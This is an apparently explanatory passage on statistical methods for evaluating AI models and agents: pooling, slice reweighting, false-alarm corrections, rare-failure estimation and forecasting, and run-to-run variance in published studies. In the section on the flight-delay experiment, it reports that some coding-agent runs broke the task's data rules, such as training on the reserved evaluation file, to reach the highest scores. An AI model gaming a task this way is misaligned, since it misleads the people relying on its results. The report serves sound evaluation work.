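Another way to handle repeated runs is to describe the whole structure in one statistical model. In a simple version, the success probability of task $i$ follows

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = a + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $a$ is the general ability of the system and $b_i$ is how much easier or harder than average the task is. The software estimates $a$, all the $b_i$ and the spread $\sigma$ together from the individual passes and failures. A task with one run and one pass doesn't get an estimated success rate of 100%. Its estimate moves towards that of the other tasks, and it moves less the more runs the task has. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Further levels can stand for topics, languages or models, and it makes no difference if some tasks have three runs and others thirty.

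NIST's publication recommends using such models, which it calls generalized linear mixed models, alongside the usual averages. On GPQA-Diamond, they gave about the same generalized accuracy as averaging, with narrower intervals. They also estimate how hard each question is, and these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. A shop that tries to balance its test set by labelling messages "easy" and "hard" may therefore not get the balance it wants. NIST adds that the narrower intervals depend on more assumptions. The shop's pool would violate the bell-curve assumption above, since it has two kinds of messages and nothing in between.

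Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offer a Bayesian version with free software in *HiBayES*. They argue that Miller's methods need roughly 20 to 30 results in every group, while a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. Pooling all the answers gives an overall score of about 78% because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts the overall score midway between the two areas, with a wide interval.

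This example doesn't show that anyone needs the more complex method. Whether coding and reasoning should count equally depends on what the score is for, and averaging the two percentages would weight them equally just as well. Luettgau and colleagues also criticize the conventional test for needing equally many questions in both areas. That is true of the paired test they chose, but an unpaired test is the natural choice for two different sets of questions. Their rule for treating two models as equivalent is also risky, because it looks at whether the narrower of the two intervals is entirely inside the wider one. An interval from three tasks is so wide that it would contain almost any other, which wouldn't show that the models perform equally well.

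The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web page describes running four AI models as agents on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, with ten repeats per task. Many tasks were solved either every time or never. A statistical model that assumed the same success rate for all tasks of a given difficulty and reasoning effort fitted these data worse than one that let the rates vary (a beta-binomial model). Using the beta-binomial model, the analysis estimated that more reasoning effort helped some of the AI models but not others. Averages with a normal approximation are least reliable for data like these. Further repeats of the same tasks also add little, because a task that always fails has almost no within-task variance to reduce.

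With so few data, the starting assumptions matter. In the example with coding and reasoning, Luettgau and colleagues assumed that differences between areas would be around 0.1 on the logarithmic scale above, but the real difference was about 1.8. With thousands of answers, the data overrode this assumption, but with only twenty, the two areas would have looked much more alike than they are. When there are only a few runs, it is therefore worth refitting the model with an assumption that allows larger differences, to see whether the conclusion changes. The same pull towards the average can help or mislead when a group of users is small.

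## The statistics of small slices and rare failures

Suppose the shop's assistant fails on 1% of ordinary messages. It fails on 10% of requests to change account details, because it sometimes helps people before they have proved the account is theirs. The shop worries about these requests and fills half of its test set with them, so it should expect a failure rate of about 5.5% on the test. In real traffic only 1% of messages are account requests, so the failure rate is 1.09%. Quoting the test average as the live failure rate would overstate it about fivefold, but nobody could tell from the live average alone that the assistant fails on 10% of account requests.

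### Reweighting to the real mix

The shop can correct the first error by measuring each slice separately and weighting it by its share of real traffic:

$$\hat p_{\text{live}} = \sum_s W_s\,\hat p_s$$

Here $W_s$ is the share of slice $s$ in traffic and $\hat p_s$ is the failure rate measured in that slice. For the shop, the estimated overall failure rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% = 1.09%. The standard error is the square root of $\sum_s W_s^2\,SE_s^2$, so a rough estimate for a rare slice adds little error to the total.

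If the shop drew 1,000 test messages at random from its traffic, it wouldn't need to reweight, and the standard error of the overall failure rate would be 0.33 points. But only about ten of the messages would be account requests, so the standard error for that slice would be 9.5 points. With 500 messages of each kind, the standard error is 0.44 points for the overall rate and 1.3 points for account requests. A shop that wants both failure rates should therefore oversample the risky slice and reweight afterwards.

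Reweighting corrects only the proportions. If the staff invent account requests that are trickier than the real ones, the 10% is wrong, and so is every total that includes it. The shares also change over time. Once fraudsters learn that the assistant is easy to fool, account requests will rise above 1% of traffic.

A failure rate also counts every failure equally. Suppose an ordinary failure costs €5 and a hijacked account costs €500. Multiplying each slice's failure rate by its share of messages and its cost per failure, then adding the results, gives an expected loss of about 55 cents per message. Account requests cause 9% of the failures but 91% of this loss. An evaluation should weight failures this way whenever they differ a lot in harm and somebody can defend the numbers. Often nobody can say, for example, how many rude replies are as bad as one hijacked account, and then it's better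 to set a separate limit for each level of severity. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, scoring severity on a scale and estimating the probability that a reply exceeds a given threshold.

A failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of incidents by multiplying a model's failure rate by the expected number of queries, and repeats the calculation for several definitions of failure. The prediction only works if real queries resemble the 90 test prompts used to measure the rate.

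### Winning every slice and losing overall

Now suppose the shop runs two versions of the assistant side by side and sends most of the complaints to version A. It counts the successes:

| | Simple questions | Complaints | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | 190 of 200 (95%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |
| Version B | 720 of 800 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |

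Version A is better than version B at both kinds of message but scores 9 points worse overall, because it received most of the hard messages. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If both versions had received half of each kind, A would have scored 82.5% and B 75%. The paradox also occurs in real data. *Probability Reversal and the Disjunction Effect in Reasoning Systems* (2017) cites two medical studies in which one treatment had a higher success rate than the other, 93% to 87% in one study and 73% to 69% in the other. When the patients from both studies were combined, its success rate was lower, 78% to 83%.

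The reversal can't happen to average scores when both versions answer the same tasks, because the mix of tasks is identical. It can happen to other measures, such as precision, the share of a content filter's warnings that are justified. Two filters can warn about different messages, so their precision can have different denominators even on the same test set. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) describes a related reversal, in which the model with the better average score per sample does worse on the same metric calculated over the whole data set at once.

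Averages can also hide a change without reversing its direction. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports that training a model to be fairer on one attribute appeared to do no harm to others, but separating ambiguous contexts from clear ones revealed significant harm to some groups.

Slice results can mislead when the assistant's replies affect which conversations fall into each slice. Language and topic are safe ways to slice because the customer determines them before the assistant replies. Conversation length is not safe because it depends partly on those replies. If a new version settles easy cases in its first reply, only hard cases become long conversations, so the success rate in long conversations falls even though no customer is worse off.

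### Wide intervals and false alarms

Small slices give wide confidence intervals. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, people found safety failures in 3 of 90 cases with Claude, a rate of 3.3% with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 9.4%. If the shop's assistant fails on 4 of 10 Polish messages, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 17% to 69%. Measuring a 10% failure rate to within 5 points takes about 140 tasks, so reaching that precision in each of 20 slices takes about 2,800.

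Checking many slices also produces false alarms. Suppose the shop tests each of 20 slices for an unusual failure rate at the standard 5% significance level. If nothing is wrong and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, a slice needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing is wrong.) This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when slices overlap. But if the uncorrected test would catch a real problem in a slice 80% of the time, the corrected test catches it only 41% of the time. Getting back to 80% takes 90% more tasks in that slice.

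Benjamini and Hochberg's method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices that it flags. The shop sorts its 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place $k$ with $0.05 \times k/20$. It finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then flags that slice and all those before it. Suppose the five smallest are as follows and the rest are above 0.05:

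| Place | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

The shop would flag five slices without a correction, one with Bonferroni, and four with Benjamini-Hochberg. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence. It limits the average share of false alarms among flagged slices over many such analyses, so any of these four could still be a false alarm.

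*PresenceBench* shows that a corrected result can leave a question open. One set-up, in which extra software steered how the model adapted to the user, had 6 safety failures in 72 cases, while the plain model had 1 in 72. The p-value was 0.116, which Holm's method, a slightly more powerful variant of Bonferroni, raised to 0.579. *PresenceBench* rightly treats the difference as a hypothesis to test. The result does not show that the extra software is safe, because the interval for the difference reaches 15.7 percentage points.

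In safety work, missing a failure usually does more harm than a false alarm, which only leads to some extra runs. So it makes sense to screen all slices at a loose threshold, then retest the flagged ones on new tasks at a strict one. The retest needs new tasks because a slice that looked bad by chance will look bad again on the same results. If the team looked through 200 possible slices before settling on 20, the correction for multiple comparisons has to count all 200.

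### Partial pooling for slices

Partial pooling, which the hierarchical models above use for single tasks, also works for slices. In its simplest form, the estimate for slice $s$ is

$$\tilde p_s = \lambda_s\,\hat p_s + (1-\lambda_s)\,\bar p, \qquad \lambda_s = \frac{B}{B + v_s}$$

where $\bar p$ is the overall failure rate, $B$ is the variance of the true rates between slices, and $v_s$ is the variance that chance adds to the slice's own result. The smaller the slice, the larger $v_s$ and the further the estimate moves towards $\bar p$.

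Suppose the overall failure rate is 5%, the slices' true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each slice has 25 test messages. A slice's own average is then typically off by about 4.4 points, and the pooled estimate by about 1.8. *SureMap* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which every group gets the overall average. That estimate is biased unless all groups are equal, but it can still do well in small samples because it varies much less. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), several pooling methods estimated group performance substantially more accurately than separate averages did, but it was still an open question how to draw valid conclusions from some of these estimates.

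Suppose the assistant's true failure rate for customers who write in Hungarian is 20%, and it fails on 5 of their 25 messages. Then $\lambda_s$ is 0.17, and the pooled estimate is 7.6%. A manager scanning a list of pooled estimates will see nothing alarming. With 1,000 Hungarian messages the estimate would be 18.4%, but a shop has few messages from small groups of users. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), a simulation study of clinical trials, reports separately on subgroups that differ from the average, because shrinkage should bias their estimates more.

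Partial pooling lowers the typical error across all slices but makes the estimates less accurate for groups that really are different. It is useful for ranking slices or planning where to test next, but poorly suited to showing that no group gets worse service. To show that, the shop should report each slice's own count and interval next to the pooled estimate, and collect more messages wherever the two diverge.

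### What zero failures rule out

If the failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives $p \approx 3/n$, the "rule of three". After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. If the shop gets 10,000 messages a month, the system could still fail on about 100 of them. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million runs without a failure.

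The rule applies within slices too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, mentions using it for subgroups of patients by age and gender. If the shop's 300 clean runs cover ten languages equally, each language has only 30 runs, and its limit is nearly 10%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how strongly a test with no failures supports a low failure rate over one twice as high. If the two rates are 0.5% and 1%, 458 prompts without a failure favour the lower rate by ten to one. AdvBench, a common test with 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that. One harmful reply in 520 would still favour the lower rate, because about five would be expected at 1%. If the rates are 0.0005% and 0.001%, equally strong evidence requires about 460,000 prompts without a failure. Kaur, who works for the security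 company APIsec, concludes that common test sets are large enough for frequent harms but orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

These limits cover only the failures that the grader catches. If it detects half of all failures, 300 clean runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2%. Wrongly failing good replies matters just as much. A grader that does this once in a thousand good replies will hide a true failure rate of one in ten thousand, unless people check everything it flags.

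### One prompt 300 times, or 300 prompts once

The rule of three also requires independent draws from the population that the claim is about. Consider two assistants that both fail on 1% of messages on average. One fails 1% of the time on every message, and the other always fails on 1% of messages and never on the rest. The table gives the chance that 300 runs show no failure at all:

| Design | 1% on every message | Always on 1% of messages |
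| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 messages, one run each | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 30 messages, ten runs each | 4.9% | 74% |
| One message, 300 runs | 4.9% | 99% |

Running 300 random messages once each puts a limit of 1% on the average failure rate for either assistant, but doesn't distinguish between them. Running one message 300 times puts the same limit on that message alone and leaves the others untested. The difference between the assistants matters because retries help only with the first, and they help an attacker who wants a forbidden answer as much as they help a customer. With the second, the shop can look for the pattern in the messages that fail and fix it.

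Published results of zero often don't show how many independent trials were run. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' reports. One came from repeated attempts at a single task, and another was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither number can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials, and a "0%" without a denominator could be a rounded figure.

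Real models seem to fail in both ways. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failure in three samples, while several prompts failed all three times. Three clean runs of a prompt are still compatible with a failure rate of 63% on it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples. Some of this increase may come from errors by the grader, which was also a language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests that a model always answered safely.

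Testing one wording many times doesn't show how a model responds to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rephrasings of each request. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer at about one in eight million, but for the worst of the 25 rephrasings it was 28%.

### Sampling where the failures are

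When failures are rare, most random runs succeed and the shop learns little from them. Stratified sampling puts more runs into slices where the shop expects failures, then reweights the results as before. Suppose account requests are 1% of traffic and fail 2% of the time, while everything else fails once in 100,000 messages. The overall failure rate is 0.021%. With 10,000 random runs, the standard error is about two thirds of that rate. Splitting the 10,000 runs evenly between account requests and other messages cuts the standard error to a third of its previous size, which would otherwise take 89,000 random runs.

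That calculation assumes the shop already knows the failure rate on ordinary messages. It will probably see no failures in its 5,000 ordinary runs, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 0.06%, nearly three times the estimated total. Stratifying measures a known danger with fewer runs, but it can't show that the other messages are safe.

Importance sampling extends the idea from a few slices to every single input or output. The evaluator draws from a different distribution $Q$, in which failures are more common than in the real distribution $P$, and gives each failure a weight that undoes the distortion:

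$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose one run in 10,000 fails under $P$, and $Q$ makes every failure 1,000 times as likely. Then 500 runs from $Q$ give about 50 failures, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. Sampling from $P$ would take more than half a million runs to reach the same precision. Real gains are much smaller because nobody can build a $Q$ that makes all failures more likely by the same factor.

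Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied this to inputs. They replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics problems with variables and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. Failures clustered around certain values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, were on versions containing the fraction 2/7. Their method samples some versions, checks which values turn up among the failures, samples those values more often, and repeats this ten times. It then mixes some of the original distribution back in so that no weight can become very large.

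In the best case, Kim and colleagues' method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling, but most gains were below tenfold and some were negligible. The 156-fold gain came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, with a majority vote over 16 answers. With a vote over four answers, the gain on the same problem was 1.06-fold. Voting filters out random errors and leaves the systematic ones, which are easier to target. Most products give the customer a single answer, so Kim and colleagues expect their method to help less there.

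Angell and colleagues instead changed the distribution of outputs for a fixed prompt. They altered the model's internal activations to make it more willing to answer harmful requests, sampled from this altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. The method requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a hosted model can't use it.

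Both kinds can fail without warning. If $Q$ rarely produces some type of failure that matters under $P$, most samples will miss that type and the estimate will usually be too low. When a sample does include such a failure, its huge weight makes the estimate jump. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates can collapse in this way even when $Q$ produces many failures. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), a search over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of zero.

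Other methods reach a rare event in stages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts its runs towards half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure. Eshra and colleagues estimate how often a model writes extremely long replies by keeping the prompts with the longest replies, generating variations of them, and repeating. Four stages that each keep the top tenth would reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. Because the prompts are random sequences of tokens, they present the results as a way to compare models, not as rates that users would see. They also point out that ordinary red teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that break a model, finds failures without giving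 a rate, and that replaying past conversations gives less precise estimates when failures are rare.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The methods described so far need at least some failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from prompts that have never produced a harmful answer. Each such prompt still has some probability of producing one, and they use the highest of these probabilities to estimate how quickly the risk of a harmful answer grows with the number of prompts.

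1. For each evaluation prompt, estimate the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the behaviour.
2. Convert it into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the tiny probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share $S$ of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, $\log S = a\psi + b$.
4. Extend the line to $S = 1/n$. The score there is the forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts in real use.

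Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. On the fitted line, 1% of prompts have a failure probability $p$ of at least one in a million, and 0.1% have a $p$ of at least one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $\log p$ for the worst prompt by two thirds, so the forecast $p$ is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the upper tail gets closer and closer to a standard shape (the Gumbel distribution), which is a line on this scale. The forecast therefore assumes that the ten highest scores are far enough into the tail to follow that line. It also assumes that evaluation prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

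Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests, written by a language model, for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their untuned base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more.

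These tests mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of 1.5. The method also forecast well which system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude to choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions. No test extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000 or changed the kind of prompt between evaluation and use.

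Angell and colleagues later used their own estimates to predict the worst case on unseen prompts, and the predictions held up. They had split 7,725 rephrasings at random, using 30% for evaluation and 70% to check the predictions. This was an easy test because the checking set was only a little more than twice the size of the evaluation set and probably contained other wordings of the same requests.

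Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method performed much worse. They used 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast.

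These factors overstate the problem for a careful user, because the forecasts used only 44 prompts. The "ten highest scores" were almost a quarter of the data, too large a share to represent the tail. With 5,000 prompts and a different set of five risk measures, the average forecast was too high for four of the five measures. The direction of the error is therefore hard to know in advance, which is a serious weakness in a safety forecast.

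Their explanation for the low forecasts applies to evaluation sets of any size. Suppose a dangerous kind of prompt makes up a share $\epsilon$ of traffic. The chance that $m$ evaluation prompts contain none of it while $n$ real prompts contain at least one is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\,\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^n\big]$$

If this kind of prompt appears once in 10,000 messages, a shop with 1,000 test prompts and 100,000 real ones has a 90% chance of seeing it only among the real ones. The line then describes only the common prompts, even if it fits them well. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its tail fits the line. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in an artificial password game, but in their first runs on real prompts it ruined the model's ordinary replies, and only a gentler version avoided this.

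If a shop knows of a rare and dangerous kind of message, it is simpler to collect enough examples for a separate slice, forecast the worst case within that slice, and use the slice's share of traffic to estimate how many such messages to expect. A low forecast offers little reassurance about kinds of message that nobody has thought of.

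## Experiments that repeat identical runs

The number of runs a test needs depends on the within-task variance, which only repeated runs can measure. Several research groups have run enough repeats to measure it, and their conclusions look contradictory at first. One group found that a few runs aren't enough to rank coding agents, while another found that the noise is too small to affect its rankings.

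### 60,000 attempts at software repairs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran the largest of these experiments in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They ran each model in two scaffolds (programs that give a model instructions and carry out its tool calls) and, in each one, at the model's recommended temperature and at 0. They ran each of the 12 resulting configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of an agent's attempt at a task.

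Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation is the more useful measure because the gap between best and worst grows with the number of passes. With ten passes, the gap is typically about three standard deviations.

Chance accounts for a spread of this size. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of tasks on average in the R2E-Gym scaffold. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, the standard deviation of its score over 500 tasks would be 2.1 points. The actual figure was 1.5, because the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

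Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread of scores for any of the six combinations of model and scaffold. Two had the same standard deviation at both temperatures, and four had a higher one at 0. A standard deviation from ten passes is itself uncertain by about a quarter, so this is good evidence that temperature 0 doesn't make scores stable, but weak evidence that it makes them less stable. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym and from 31.4% to 20.4% in the other scaffold, nano-agent. Devstral-2, a larger model from the French company Mistral, stayed at about 64% in nano-agent. A team that tested DeepSWE-preview at temperature 0 for a product that runs at temperature 1 would underestimate its score by up to 15 points.

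Two runs of the same task usually diverge within the first few percent of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first different token typically came at position 5 at temperature 1 and at position 56 at temperature 0. In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a task to add a method to Django, a widely used web framework, shared their first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and passed. The example shows how a failure can begin, but an early difference doesn't indicate that a run will fail, since nearly all pairs of runs diverge early and most still end with the same result.

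Retries made a large difference. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. The largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5 was 24.9 points. The paper's introduction describes this as the largest gap between the optimistic and the pessimistic measure, but the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 for DeepSWE-preview was 37.4 points.

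At the median spread, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 passes with each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. With one pass each, only differences of about 6 points or more are reliably detectable. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that many published improvements of 2 or 3 points measured with single passes may be noise. Some choices affect scores far more than chance does. For example, moving Devstral-2 from nano-agent to R2E-Gym lowered its score by almost 29 points.

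These run counts treat the 500 tasks as fixed. Claiming a 2-point gain on software repairs in general may also require more tasks. By Miller's formula, 500 tasks are too few, regardless of the number of passes, if the true difference between two agents varies across tasks with a standard deviation above 16 points.

### One task, 52 times

Averaging over 500 tasks doesn't help a team that gives an agent a single job. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studies this situation with one machine-learning task, in which the agent has to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score is the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight as riskier than an on-time one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Every score is computed on one million flights that the agents never see.

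The main experiment combined three coding agents with two open models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The starting program scored 0.7148. The pairings raised this to averages between 0.7361 and 0.7456, so the best and the worst were 0.0095 apart. The typical standard deviation across identical runs was larger, at 0.0107. If two agents on the same model are run three times each, the weaker one has the higher average in 28% to 44% of cases. Telling such agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

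Even a clear improvement was hard to detect from single runs. Over about 150 runs of each model, GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher on average than the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, a difference of about seven standard errors. When only one run of each was compared, the smaller model still scored higher 28% of the time.

However, a few attempts were enough to get a better program. With GLM-5.3 Flash, the median result rose from 0.7385 for one attempt to 0.7473 for the best of three. One attempt with the larger model gave 0.7482, at about 15 times the list price per run. Choosing the best attempt worked because the agents had a second set of flights for evaluation, and the runs ranked in almost exactly the same order on that set as on the hidden flights.

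The team also has to check for cheating before it picks a winner. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on the file reserved for evaluation. These ten runs produced the seven highest scores in the experiment. Excluding the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the differences between the pairings' averages, so a team that looked only at averages could easily have missed the problem. A team that kept the top result without checking it would probably have delivered a program that broke the rules.

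### Intraclass correlation

Two agents with the same average can differ in how often they contradict themselves. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose publishing a second number next to each score, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Psychologists and medical researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements of the same person agree. In the notation used above,

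$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + w}$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 for an agent that always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, and 0 for an agent with the same success rate on every task. For the shop's assistant, it is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.15), or 0.375. The ICC is also the correlation between two runs of the same task.

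Mustahsan and colleagues at the search company You.com ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. They used the 165 public questions of GAIA, which come in three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. A language model graded the answers. The table shows results for two OpenAI models with web search. Its last column is the chance that two runs of the same question get different grades, which is $2\mu(1-\mu)(1-\mathrm{ICC})$, where $\mu$ is the accuracy.

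| Test | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Two runs disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 15% |
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 18% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 12% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

Mustahsan and colleagues read GPT-4o's low ICC on level 3 as a sign that single runs there are essentially unreliable, and GPT-5's higher ICC as a gain in consistency. Both readings conflict with the last column. Two runs of GPT-4o disagreed less often on level 3 than in any other row, because it nearly always failed. Runs of GPT-5 disagreed twice as often. A low ICC can mean either that an agent is erratic or that the tasks are about equally hard for it, so the chance that two runs disagree is easier to interpret.

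For the same reason, their rule that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises is poor advice. Following it would mean dismissing any improvement that makes a test uniformly easy. The paired standard error is the right measure for judging whether a gain is real.

They also recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for simpler tasks and at least 32 for complex ones, because their ICC estimates kept falling as they added runs. On level 3, the estimate for GPT-4o was 0.43 with two runs and 0.30 with 64. Much of this fall occurs because they estimate $\tau^2$ as the variance of the questions' observed averages, which still includes random variation of $w/N$. Subtracting $w/N$ would remove most of the fall, so a usable estimate should need fewer runs than they suggest.

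### The grader's share of the noise

The 64 runs per question don't separate the agent's variation from the grader's. *MM-ToolSandBox* compared regrading fixed transcripts with repeating the whole evaluation. It concludes that both kinds of noise are small and that neither changed the ranking of the models.

That conclusion rests on three repeats each of GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6, a large open model. With three repeats, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. For Kimi 2.6, the grader alone appears to vary more (0.79 points) than the grader and the agent together (0.70). If the two vary independently, their true combined variation can't be smaller than the grader's alone. The two models also tie at 41.5% in the main results, so there was almost no ranking for the variation to change.

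Systematic differences between graders were much larger than random ones. Claude 4.5 Opus, the strongest agent, succeeded in 48.8% of scenarios when graded by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the default grader, 53.5% when graded by Gemini 3.0 Flash, and 58.5% when graded by an open Qwen model. The agents ranked in nearly the same order under all three graders. However, the Qwen grader favoured Qwen agents, scoring them 6.8 points higher than Gemini did, compared with 1.3 points higher for other agents.

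To check the absolute level of the grader's scores, three experts independently judged the same 100 transcripts. By majority vote, they passed 44, while the default grader passed 34. Repeating that grader a thousand times would give a very precise score, but it would still be about 10 points too low.

When a program does the grading, this source of noise can be very small. In the flight-delay experiment, retraining and rescoring a delivered program changed its AUC by about 0.0002, roughly a fiftieth of the standard deviation between runs.

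### Why the studies seem to disagree

| Study | Tasks behind one score | Standard deviation between repeats | Differences of interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 | 0.7–1.8 points | 2–3 points, the size of many claimed gains |
| *MM-ToolSandBox* | 258 | 0.7–1.2 points | 37 points between the weakest and the strongest model |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | 1 | 0.0107 AUC | 0.0095 AUC between the lowest and the highest pairing |

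Averaging explains part of the difference. DeepSWE-preview's results have a within-task variance of about 0.11, so a single run of a single task has a standard deviation of about 34 points. Averaging over 500 tasks divides this by the square root of 500, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for the benchmark score. An agent can therefore have a fairly steady benchmark score even if its results on any one task vary widely between runs.

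The rest depends on which systems the researchers compared. *MM-ToolSandBox* includes models with 4 billion parameters alongside the best commercial ones, and a standard deviation of 1 point is too small to hide a 37-point difference. It could easily reverse the order of the top two, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are 0.7 points apart. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka instead chose three agents that had all done well in an earlier round, so the differences between them were small from the start.

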